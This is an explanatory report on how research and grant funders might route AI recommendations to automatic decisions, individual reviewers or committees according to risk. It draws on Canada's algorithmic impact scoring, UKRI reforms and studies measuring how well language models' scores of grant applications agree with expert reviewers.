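# Risk-tiered human review of AI recommendations in funding decisions

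## How funders decide, and where AI recommendations enter

In risk-tiered human review, a funder matches the amount of human checking to the risk of each AI recommendation. A recommendation may take effect without human review if it is probably right and would do little harm if wrong, while a person or committee checks any that is doubtful or would do serious harm if wrong. The funder can be a research council, a charitable foundation, a government department that pays subsidies, or a lender. An AI recommendation is a model's proposal to approve, reject or further examine an application or a single item, such as one invoice in a claim for payment.

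### From application to payment

A grant programme usually starts with an eligibility check. Staff check whether the programme serves that kind of applicant and whether the form is complete. An AI recommendation at this stage is a judgement on whether the application meets a rule, such as "reject, no audited accounts attached". *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook that the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) produced with 13 research funders, lists eligibility checks among current uses of AI, along with similarity checks between proposals and quality checks on written reviews.

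Staff then look for experts to review the application. The Swiss National Science Foundation partly automates this step. Its software converts the title and abstract of each proposal, and those of each potential reviewer's publications, into vectors (strings of numbers that encode the content of a text). It then compares the vectors and assigns reviewers to all proposals in one pass, while balancing workloads and avoiding conflicts of interest. Scientific officers check the result. The foundation compared the system's top five choices with the reviewers people had picked. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that the best version agreed with people's choices 92% of the time in the life sciences and 88% in mathematics, natural sciences and technology, but only 68% in the social sciences and humanities, where scholars write more books and publish more often in languages other than English.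 Although the algorithm doesn't reject proposals, a historian whose proposal goes to the wrong reviewer may have a worse chance of funding, and the final score won't show that the match was poor.

Expert review and the panel come next. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), at least three experts critique each application and score it from 1 to 9, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). A panel normally discusses the better-scoring half, and NIH averages the scores from all panel members. Programme staff weigh the outcome against the funding institute's priorities and draw up a funding plan, and the institute's leaders make the awards. An AI recommendation at this stage could be a predicted score, a rank, or an estimated probability that the experts would reject the application.

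NIH already rations committee time without any AI. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) explains that, with more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round, the agency has cut the share that most panels discuss to 30–35%. Applications in the middle third are labeled "competitive but not discussed" and can still be funded, while those in the lowest third are not discussed and have no prospect of funding. Every application still receives three written critiques. The new idea is to sort applications by a model's output, and perhaps to drop the three critiques for some tiers.

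Funders usually check the winner before signing an award. The US Department of Transportation uses AI to run background checks on the lead researchers of shortlisted applications, looking for links to the Chinese Communist Party's leadership or to Russian oligarchs, according to a talk by the department's AI adviser reported in The Vanguard USA's *DOT AI screens research grants for China, Russia links*. He did not say how many grants were checked, and the department's public inventory of AI uses omits the tool, so outsiders cannot tell how often it wrongly flags a researcher.

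Payment and monitoring follow the award. A tool at the US Department of Labor checks grant documents for anomalies, delays and rule breaches. An agency document quoted in FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants that don’t align with Trump’s agenda* describes all the tool's findings as advisory. Newman-Griffis and colleagues see this stage as a good candidate for automation because procedures are more standard and outside experts are less involved. In the most automated version they describe, a case handler steps in only when the system cannot verify that the grantee has complied.

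### Competitions, entitlements and loans

What an error means depends on the kind of scheme. When a scheme has a fixed budget, applicants compete for the same money. According to *How we make decisions*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, sorts applications into a top tier with priority, a middle tier whose success depends on the remaining budget, and a bottom tier that is not competitive. Where tiers are impractical, UKRI ranks applications by score and funds them in order until the money runs out.

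A wrongful approval funds an application that should not have received money. In such a competition, this tends to cause a wrongful rejection, the refusal of an application that deserved funding or at least full review, because it uses up a grant that a better application would have won.

An entitlement scheme pays everyone who meets the published rules, as many farm subsidies do. One claimant's payment does not directly reduce another's, so an error in one claim does not affect the others. Many of the questions also have answers that someone can look up, such as whether the claimant farms the land. Formula funding is an intermediate case. UKRI (2021) describes it as a model in which an algorithm calculates the amount of an award after the decision to fund has been made.

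Loans differ again because the lender expects the money back. For one type of innovation loan, UKRI has a credit committee decide the final terms, amount and length, so the decision is more than a yes or no. Lenders also find out later whether a borrower repaid, at least for the loans they made. Research funders get no comparable signal, since nobody observes what a rejected project would have discovered, so some of the better evidence on AI recommendations comes from lending.

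### Three routes and two errors

A funder that receives an AI recommendation can send it down one of three routes:

- **Automatic decision:** the recommendation takes effect before any person has looked at the case.
- **Check by an individual reviewer:** a person examines the case and can override the recommendation, that is, decide differently.
- **Committee sign-off:** a group deliberates and takes the decision together.

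Escalation means moving a case to a route with more human review. These routes vary. When models at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain flag a proposal, for example, the foundation rejects it only if two reviewers agree. The phrase "human in the loop" does little to specify how much review a case gets, because it covers anything from one official's glance to a day of committee debate.

To distinguish the errors, suppose a model screens 100 applications, 20 of which deserve full review.

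| | Deserve full review | Do not deserve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation: keep | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| AI recommendation: reject | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of applications that are deserving, here 20%. Recall is the share of those that the screen keeps, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. If the funder lets all 62 rejections take effect automatically, two will be wrongful rejections. Reviewers will still read the 20 weak applications that the screen keeps, so these are not yet wrongful approvals, but they add to the review burden, which is the time, money and delay that reviewing involves. In an entitlement scheme that paid automatically on the model's recommendation, the same 20 would be wrongful approvals.

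Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a model's recommendations. The model in the table is correct on 78 of 100 applications, while a rule that rejected every application unread would be correct on 80 but have a recall of zero.

The results of a screen depend as much on the base rate as on the model. In the European Research Council's call for Starting Grants that closed in October 2026, 7,710 applicants are competing for about 373 grants, or one for every twenty applicants, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. The success rate depends on the budget, while the base rate depends on the quality of the field, but the success rate indicates how low the base rate can go if "deserving" means deserving one of the grants on offer. If the same screen is applied to 2,000 applications, of which 100 deserve full review, it keeps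 90 of those 100 and 475 of the other 1,900. Recall is still 90%, but only about one in six of the applications it keeps deserves full review, compared with nearly half in the table. About one in 144 rejections is now a mistake, compared with one in 31 before, so anyone checking rejections by hand has to read far more of them to find an error.

### Why the question has become pressing

Applications are growing faster than the supply of people who can judge them. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, RoRI's director, examined hundreds of thousands of applications to 12 research funders in a comment for *Nature*. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports their finding that applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024, and 57% between 2022 and 2025. If both figures cover the same funders, applications grew by about a third in 2025 alone. Increases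 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

The rise began soon after the launch of ChatGPT, and Rees and Wilsdon think AI has played a significant part. But Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) also quotes them as saying it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" whether or how AI use explains the changes. They are right to be cautious. Applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose by 60% in a year, but the council had also widened eligibility, from researchers two to seven years past their doctorate to anyone within ten years of it. Some of the increase must come from people who could not apply before.

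It is less clear how the quality of applications has changed, which matters more for screening than why their number has grown. Rees and Wilsdon report that the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees calls this "quality compression", in which AI improves the weakest proposals but not the best, and reviewers struggle to tell excellent from adequate. The comparison starts four years before ChatGPT, so AI may not account for all of the fall. Mari Moora, vice-rector for research at Estonia's University of Tartu, who has sat on a European Research Council panel, told ERR News that average scientific quality has not risen, and that many of the extra applications she read were dull, poor and probably machine-written. If Moora is right, a model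 might safely remove a large number of weak applications. But if Rees and Wilsdon are right, few weak applications remain, and a screen that rejects a large share will reject some that deserve a reading. Their data from 12 funders carry more weight than one panel member's impression, though polished prose could have made the quality threshold easier to pass.

Either way, reviewers have more to read. In Britain, four in five applicants to the innovation agency Innovate UK now use generative AI. As a result, according to the Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System*, a plausible application takes much less work to write but no less to assess. The Estonian Research Council assigns three assessors to every project. Its director, Kristiina Tõnnisson, told ERR Novaator in *Euroopa tippgrantide sõel tiheneb, Eesti kaalub teadlastele lisatuge* that this takes enormous resources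 and that funders are discussing whether to ask for fewer expert opinions.

### What funders use AI for now

Most research funders have so far limited AI to administrative tasks. DORA's *Navigating AI in funding* (2026) reports on two meetings that the organisation behind the Declaration on Research Assessment held in March with more than 40 funder representatives. It finds that most prohibit AI in scientific triage, while several use it to match applications with assessors. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest that legitimate use might still be limited to administration, with peers judging the content of applications. This division is only a rough guide to risk, because an administrative step such as an eligibility check can end an application as surely as a bad review.

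Political screening can also affect a proposal without deciding its outcome. NIH has added a text-analysis tool that scans proposals for terms such as "racism" and "vaccination refusal" to check whether they fit the agency's priorities, according to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026), which draws on *The New York Times*. A flag only leads to a closer look, but some flagged proposals wait while applicants rewrite them, so a flag can cause delay and extra work even when the funder ends up approving the proposal.

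A few funders have begun testing AI to assess the merits of proposals. In *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, Stanford Impact Labs, a funder at Stanford University, describes its attempt to automate its first cut, from more than 70 letters of interest a year to about 15. Several AI agents analysed each proposal. A final agent then made over a thousand comparisons between pairs of proposals, and a chess-style rating system used the results to rank them. The run took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. On more than 200 past applications, the AI was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying those that eventually won funding. But only proposals that those same reviewers had shortlisted could win funding, so the test could not credit the AI with finding a good proposal they had missed. Stanford Impact Labs still has people review every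 proposal.

The Estonian Research Council is running a similar comparison, in which large language models assess projects that human experts have already evaluated. The council first considered a system of its own, but found that solutions built for Estonia performed considerably worse. ERR News' *Prorector* reports that Moora, on behalf of the University of Tartu, objected that the council's letter to researchers did not explain what task the AI would perform or where the data would go. Moora also warned that unconventional ideas and some disciplines might fare badly, and that researchers may start tailoring their applications to the algorithm. Another objection was that human assessors declare conflicts of interest and put their reputations at risk, while an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal influenced by AI may be unable to find out the reasons for it.

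Tõnnisson replied that the experiment exists to answer such questions, that the models run in closed environments, and that the lead researchers had consulted their teams and nobody had objected. She hopes to have the first conclusions before Christmas 2026. The experiment can address some of Moora's points by showing whether the models mark down unusual projects that experts liked, or do worse in particular fields. But the applicants in the sample wrote for people, so the results cannot show how applicants will behave once they know that a model reads their work. Agreement with past experts also does not establish that the models or the experts were right. UKRI's planned trial on past applications, one of the measures in Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, will face the same limits.

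Funders are testing AI themselves, but several forbid their reviewers to use it. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows assessors to polish the language of a review with generative AI. They may not enter any part of the application into it or ask it for a summary or evaluation. Most of the funders at DORA's meetings have a similar rule, chiefly to protect confidential ideas, though the German Research Foundation is considering guidance on safe use instead. Funders largely rely on trust that reviewers will follow these rules. In September 2026 the appeals committee of the Croatian Science Foundation said it had reasonable grounds to suspect that reviewers had used AI to write their assessments, as srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte* reports. Where that happens, the panel receives an AI recommendation under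 the reviewer's name, and the funder cannot decide how much checking it needs.

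## Classifying a recommendation by risk

A funder can rate the risk of a whole AI system once, or rate each recommendation the system produces. If a foundation uses one model both to check small travel grants and to screen applications for £2 million research centres, a single rating for the model will be too strict for the grants or too lax for the centres. But if the foundation rates only individual cases, it can miss harm that adds up across them. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of 10,000 eligible claims for £500, each mistake looks trivial, but 200 people lose £100,000 between them, and they may all live in one region whose paperwork the model misreads. A funder therefore needs to rate the system to decide whether automatic decisions are acceptable at all, and then rate each recommendation to decide which ones can be automatic.

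### Rating the system: Canada's directive

Canada's federal government rates systems under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. The latest amendment listed in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* dates from 24 June 2025. The directive covers software that only assists an official as well as software that decides alone, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid a rating by having someone sign off every AI recommendation. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists grants among the decision types that officials can select.

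Officials produce the rating by filling in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when they start designing a system and again before it goes live. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, in which 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points. Questions about data carry the most points (55), followed by those about the impact of decisions (52). The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. In the 2025 wording, officials must say how easy a decision would be to reverse, how long its effects might last, and how much harm would follow if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone.

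Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as audit trails and consultation, and are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these, or 62 points, deducts 15% from its risk score. For example, a grant-screening system with 96 risk points has 57% of the maximum, which puts it in level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 81.6, or 48% of the maximum, which puts it in level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would get no deduction and stay in level III.

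| Level | Score | Likely effects of a decision | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | System may decide without direct human involvement | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | Same as level I | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | A human must make the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
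| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | Same as level III | Treasury Board |

The score bands come from the current tool. The other columns follow the draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which preceded the 2025 revision. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required human decisions only at levels III and IV, but it required no approval for systems at levels I and II. Under the draft, staff still do quality assurance for systems at levels I and II and can override them. At levels III and IV, people review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments must also record overrides and use them to find and correct problems.

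The human role in each decision is the same at levels III and IV, but the system itself gets more scrutiny at level IV. Two outside experts must review it at that level, compared with one at levels II and III. The directive therefore helps a funder decide whether a person must be involved, but not whether to use one reviewer or a committee.

The scoring has weaknesses that a funder should avoid copying. Because the points are added together, a system with all 52 impact points and no others would score 31% and fall in level II. It would need about 34 more points to reach level III. A system with such serious effects would probably get them, since it would tend to use sensitive data, but it would be safer to put any system with severe and irreversible effects in the upper levels automatically. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option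 when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it makes a poorly understood system look safer.

Even a sensible rating for a whole system doesn't show which individual cases carry more risk. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a model that helps prioritise employment-insurance cases scored 30 under an older version of the questionnaire, which put it in level I. That seems reasonable for a tool that mostly changes the order of work, but the same rating applies to a routine file and to an urgent one that the model has wrongly moved to the back of the queue.

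### What makes one recommendation riskier than another

Award size is the obvious first measure of risk, because it caps the money that a wrongful approval can waste. It is a weaker guide to the harm of a wrongful rejection. Refusing £5,000 to a food bank with no reserves may do more damage than refusing £500,000 to a university with other sources of income. Size also does little to separate low-risk from high-risk cases where most awards are large. According to the National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), the average competitive award at UKRI was about £0.5 million in 2022–23, so a rule that automated decisions only on awards under £10,000 would probably save UKRI little work on the 28,866 competitive applications it assessed the following year.

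Risk also depends on whether the system recommends approval, rejection or further examination. Wrongful rejections are harder to notice because staff usually see nothing more of the project, whereas approved projects submit progress reports and accounts. The Canadian draft gives refusals extra protection by requiring departments, from level II upwards, to explain the main factors behind a denial of benefits and how officials used the system's output. A recommendation to examine an application further carries the least risk because a person will read the application anyway, but too many such recommendations will overwhelm the reviewers.

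How easily a funder can reverse an error depends partly on the terms of the scheme. A funder that pays in instalments after progress checks can stop a bad award early. A refusal does less lasting harm if the applicant can reapply within months than if the call runs only once every five years or the researcher's contract ends before the next one. A funder can therefore lower the risk of a recommendation by changing its payment or resubmission rules, without improving the model.

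Model confidence is the model's estimate of the chance that its recommendation is right. It is useful for sorting cases only if it is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 5% of recommendations with a stated 5% chance of error turn out wrong. Even then, it indicates only how likely an error is, so a funder still needs some measure of the harm an error would cause.

An application may also be unlike anything in the model's past data. Staff can measure this by converting applications into vectors, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does to match proposals with reviewers, and calculating the distance from a new application to its nearest predecessors. When the distance is long, the model's past accuracy is poor evidence of whether its recommendation is right. The project may still be worth funding. The National Audit Office reports UKRI's appetite for risk in choosing projects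 as "open to bold", which means taking high risks for potentially high rewards. A funder with that policy should give unusual proposals more human review without marking them down for being unusual.

Integrity flags cover signs such as copied text, a bank account that two applicants share, or an identity that the funder can't confirm. Many will have innocent explanations, so a flag justifies escalation but not refusal. A conflict of interest instead affects who can do the review. UKRI's *Funding assessment and decision making policy and principles* commits the agency to identifying and managing conflicts among reviewers, panellists and staff. If the applicant's business partner checks an AI recommendation, the check may be worse than none, because it makes a biased decision look independent.

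### Sign-off limits and split awards

Funders that limit how much money each official can commit already sort cases by size. A funder might let a programme officer approve up to £25,000 and a director up to £250,000, and require a committee above that. The same limits can easily be used to decide who reviews an AI recommendation, with a lower limit added for automatic decisions. Staff already know the limits, and auditors can check them. Canada similarly requires a more senior official to approve an AI system when its impact level is higher.

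Sign-off limits exist to control spending, so they apply to approvals. An official without the authority to award £2 million may still be free to reject an application for that amount. A funder that uses these limits to classify AI recommendations should apply them to the amount requested, whether the recommendation is to approve or reject.

Inflation also pushes awards into higher tiers. At 3% a year, a £25,000 limit loses about a quarter of its real value in a decade, so a growing share of modest awards needs senior review. Canada raised its federal contracting limits for this reason in January 2026 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Contracting Policy Notice 2026-1*, 2026). Those limits apply to procurement, but grant limits lose value in the same way.

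Applicants and officials can also get round a limit by splitting an award. A £60,000 project becomes three £20,000 projects, and the programme officer can sign all of them. This isn't always dishonest, because some projects have separate phases. Automation makes splitting harder to notice. An officer who reads three similar applications in a week may become suspicious, but software that scores each application separately will miss the connection unless someone has programmed it to check for related applications. Splitting can also go unnoticed within a single claim if the system approves invoices one by one.

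The remedy is to apply the limit to the total for linked applications over, say, 12 months. Applications could count as linked if they share an applicant, address, bank account or project. Staff can also count the awards just below and just above a limit. If a scheme makes 40 awards between £24,000 and £25,000 but only five between £25,000 and £26,000, someone should find out why. The reason may be harmless, since applicants who know the limit may trim their budgets to get a faster decision.

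### UKRI's measures from October 2026

UKRI is adding human review for some applications and reducing it for others. Innovate UK lists eight measures that UKRI is introducing from October 2026. One is in-person verification, such as interviews, for "higher-risk awards where additional assurances are required". Another is a test in which UKRI staff triage applications first and can reject them without sending them to outside experts. The announcement does not define a higher-risk award, so programme staff will need a way to classify awards before they can apply in-person verification consistently.

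Interviews have an advantage over a second reading because they produce new evidence. Another reviewer may learn little more from a fluent proposal written with AI, but a few questions could show whether the applicant understands the method. Interviews can also favour people who interview well. According to UKRI's *Improving MRC funding through continued community engagement*, the Medical Research Council, which is part of UKRI, plans to use structured questions and standard criteria and to monitor outcomes for disparities.

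Desk rejection moves some refusals from a panel to individual members of staff. If staff reject only obvious failures, this saves outside experts time and does little harm. But if they start to reject proposals that are merely unfamiliar, the wrongful rejections will be very hard to detect. UKRI could measure how often this happens by sending a random sample of desk-rejected proposals to full review. It is working on desk rejection with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland.

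Other measures change how many applications arrive and who reads them. UKRI will do more to limit applications where it expects high demand, and will let programme directors choose an assessment method to suit each scheme's scale. It will also expand distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, and try out weighted criteria that balance excellence against the scheme's strategic aims. For government and societal priorities, it will concentrate on larger and longer-term investments. There will be fewer of these applications to read, but each mistake will cost more, so a larger share of decisions will belong in the highest risk tier.

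UKRI has promised to halve processing times by 2031, with a target of 90 days for applicant-led bids, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). It can hardly interview everyone on that timetable, so the benefit of interviews will depend on how well staff pick the awards that need them.

### Three ways of combining the factors

With fixed rules, staff work down a list, and the first rule that fits determines the review route. Integrity flags usually come first, so they override the other rules. Fixed rules are easy to explain to applicants, but a £250,000 threshold can send requests for £249,000 and £251,000 down different routes.

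A points system adds up a score for each factor. A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of harm on the other, and each cell gives a review route. Both depend heavily on the weights. The Innovation and Research Caucus describes an audit of 34,869 assessments at Innovate UK, which found that the agency's ten scoring criteria were working as a single judgement and that weighting them equally affected which projects won money. Those criteria measured merit, but risk points can have the same fault. If four questions all reflect whether an applicant is new to the funder, the score counts that concern four times.

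The remaining method is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability that the recommendation is wrong multiplied by the loss the error would cause.

Three invented applications show how far the methods can diverge.

| | Village hall | University consortium | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | £9,000 for heating | £900,000 for a laboratory | £60,000 for a study unlike any past application |
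| AI recommendation | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Model's stated chance of error | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversibility | Partial: hall can reapply in spring | Partial: funder can stop after the first instalment | Poor: the call runs only once |
| Cost of an error | £40,000, because the hall closes for the winter | £150,000, the first instalment | £60,000 |

Under the funder's fixed rules, requests up to £10,000 with a stated chance of error below 5% are decided automatically, other requests up to £250,000 go to an individual reviewer, and larger ones go to a committee.

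The points system gives each recommendation zero to two points each for its size, how hard it is to reverse, how likely it is to be wrong, and how much the application differs from past ones. A recommendation to reject gets one more point. Recommendations with up to two points take effect automatically, those with three to five go to a reviewer, and those with six or more go to a committee.

Under the expected-loss method, cases below £500 are automatic and those above £5,000 go to a committee.

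| | Fixed rules | Points | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village hall | Automatic | Automatic (2 points) | Reviewer (£1,600) |
| University consortium | Committee | Reviewer (3 points) | Reviewer (£1,500) |
| Independent researcher | Reviewer | Committee (6 points) | Reviewer (£1,800) |

The methods disagree on all three cases. Only expected loss includes the closure of the hall, because the other two methods use the size of the award as a stand-in for harm. The expected losses for the hall and the consortium are also almost equal, although the consortium is asking for a hundred times as much, because the funder can stop paying it after the first instalment. For the researcher, expected loss does worse than points because it uses the model's 3% chance of error without adjustment. If staff think the chance of error for such an unusual proposal is nearer 20%, the expected loss rises to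 £12,000 and the case goes to the committee.

Suppose the consortium's leader is also married to one of the funder's programme officers. If flagging this conflict of interest adds two points, the total rises from three to five, and the case still goes to an individual reviewer, who could be a close colleague of that officer. Low scores on other factors have kept the total down despite a serious conflict. The conflict is also hard to include in an expected-loss calculation, because nobody can say how much it raises the probability of error. A rule that sends the case to a committee with no connection to the couple handles it best.

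A sensible scheme would therefore use rules for flags and legal limits, and expected loss for everything else, provided the funder has enough past decisions to estimate how often the model errs. A new scheme has no such record, so a short points list may be better than calculating expected loss from guessed probabilities.

### Where the ranking goes wrong

Risk matrices can rank cases in the wrong order even when every input is correct. Suppose a funder's middle band for likelihood runs from 5% to 20%, and its middle band for harm from £10,000 to £100,000. A case with a 19% chance of a £95,000 error falls in the middle cell and goes to a reviewer. A case with a 6% chance of a £110,000 error falls in the next cell up and goes to a committee. The committee therefore gets the case with an expected loss of £6,600, while the reviewer gets the one with an expected loss of £18,050.

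The middle cell covers expected losses from £500 to £20,000. Narrower bands reduce the problem but don't remove it. The ordering is least reliable when the costliest errors are also the least likely, because many cases then rate high on one side of the grid and low on the other, and the bands can't show which rating outweighs the other. This could easily happen in funding if large applications come with fuller documents that are easier for a model to classify.

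Confidence scores have a different fault. They can be highest where there is least evidence to support them, which affects unusual proposals most. A simple classifier adds up the evidence for and against an application, then converts the total into a probability. In a common version, the logistic model, a total of −3 gives a 95% probability that rejection is right, and −6 gives 99.8%. If nearly all past applications scored between −3 and 3, there are almost no past cases to show whether the model is right at −6. A proposal that combines two fields in an unfamiliar vocabulary might still score −6, and the model would then give a 99.8% probability that rejecting it is right.

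Checking calibration across all cases can miss a high error rate among unusual proposals. If a model recommends 1,000 rejections, each with a stated 3% chance of error, and 30 turn out to be wrong, it looks perfectly calibrated. But if 20 of the proposals were highly unusual and six of those rejections were wrong, the error rate is 30% among the unusual proposals and about 2.4% among the other 980.

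A funder can reduce the danger by sending the applications least like past ones, perhaps the top 5%, to a person regardless of the model's confidence. Because the measure of similarity depends largely on wording, it may flag an ordinary project described in unusual prose and miss an original idea described in standard language. It will miss more original ideas if applicants use AI to make their proposals read more like past winners.

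## How accurate AI recommendations on applications are

To calculate an expected loss, a funder needs to know how often its model is wrong. This is fairly easy to measure for eligibility, because anyone can check whether an application includes audited accounts. It is harder for a judgement such as whether a proposal for a new vaccine deserves £500,000, because there is no answer to look up. The project's results don't settle the question either, since a sensible idea can fail because of an unforeseeable side effect. Researchers who test AI on applications therefore mostly compare its output with expert opinion, and experts often disagree.

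### How far experts agree

Two statistics are common in this research. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same applications. It is 1 if the orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, rather than between reviewers or from chance. Researchers usually consider an intraclass correlation of 0.75 or more good.

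Reviewers seldom reach that level. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. The intraclass correlation was 0.26, so about a quarter of the variation in individual scores reflected differences between proposals. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites similar figures of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder that had already tried to improve agreement.

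Averaging several reviewers' scores makes the result more reliable. If one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers' scores has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With an *r* of 0.26, three reviewers reach 0.51, and it takes nine to reach 0.75. Few funders can find nine reviewers for every application.

Hesselberg and colleagues also studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, where average intraclass correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3.1% of the disagreement came from some reviewers consistently differing from their colleagues more than others did. Most of it was specific to the application or had no identifiable source, so correcting for particular reviewers wouldn't remove much of it.

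Agreement between reviewers also depends on which applications a study includes. According to *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (2024), seven earlier studies reported intraclass correlations between 0.00 and 0.50, but several covered only a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%, and agreement was better across the full range. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* reports very high agreement even between reviewers working independently. A funder should therefore compare a model with its own reviewers, because a correlation of 0.25 with their scores could be nearly as high as the correlation between two reviewers at one funder and much lower at another.

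### Scores for 2,267 British applications

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on ordinary research grants. It covered 2,267 applications to four open UKRI calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. UKRI kept the applications in a secure system without internet access, so the researchers could test only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, plus DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. Each Gemma model scored every application ten times, with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the results. The other two models ran slowly, so they scored each application five times.

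The largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did best. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.26 with rankings based on reviewers' average scores, and 0.17 with rankings based on the scores panel members gave before their meeting. Thelwall and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. Given two applications, Gemma would therefore pick the one that reviewers preferred 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

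Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Gemma's correlation with the average of several reviewers was higher, at 0.26, but an average is easier to match because it contains less noise than one reviewer's score.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how informative a Gemma score is. If reviewers are interchangeable, one reviewer's score would have a correlation of about 0.49 (the square root of 0.242) with the average from enough reviewers for chance to cancel out. Gemma's score would have a correlation of about 0.38 with that average (0.186 divided by 0.49). The model therefore adds information, but less than one more reviewer would.

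Gemma's scores agreed less with those of panel members, with a correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members. The comparison is partly unfair because panel members, unlike Gemma, had seen the same reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably made their scores more similar. They also scored only shortlisted applications, which are harder to tell apart.

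Gemma also received less of each application than reviewers did, because the researchers had only the "vision" and "approach" sections. Reviewers could also read about the team, budget, ethics and data management. Thelwall and colleagues therefore consider their correlations conservative. That is plausible, but more text doesn't always help, as an earlier Swedish study shows.

### Ranks and absolute scores

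All six models gave higher average scores than the reviewers, and nearly all varied their scores less. In the larger social science call, reviewers' scores averaged 4.09 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.83. The best Gemma model's scores averaged 4.86, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If UKRI rejected every application that scored below 4, and the scores followed a bell curve, it would reject about 340 of the 752 applications using the reviewers' scores and probably none using Gemma's.

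A cut-off that works for people is therefore useless for a model's raw scores. A funder can use past decisions to convert the scores to the human scale, or apply the cut-off to ranks, for example by sending the lowest tenth for a quick check. But a rank cut-off selects the same share of applications even in a year when all of them are good. Rees and Wilsdon found that only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025. If a funder automatically rejected the lowest tenth of such a pool, at least half of the rejected applications would have met the threshold, even if the ranking were perfect.

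Some researchers have a model compare proposals in pairs instead of scoring them, as in the Stanford Impact Labs trial. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, did this with proposals for experiments on three neutron instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared every pair of proposals in each round, which takes 1,225 comparisons for 50 proposals. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model to convert wins and losses into strengths. Under this model, the probability that proposal *i* beats proposal *j* is *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ), so a proposal of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times out of four.

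The resulting rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the round, with most around 0.6. These correlations are much higher than in the British study, but it isn't clear that the pairwise method is the reason, because the proposals were two pages long and all concerned one type of equipment, and the model was different. Ding and colleagues also used the human scores to break ties in the model's ranking, which raises the correlation slightly. They report that correlations reach at least 0.5 once they remove the 10% of proposals on which the model and reviewers disagreed most, but those are the proposals where a funder most needs to know which of the two is right.

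A ranking also gives no probability of error, which the expected-loss method needs. To get one, a funder has to count how many past applications in each part of the ranking deserved a different decision.

### What the models miss

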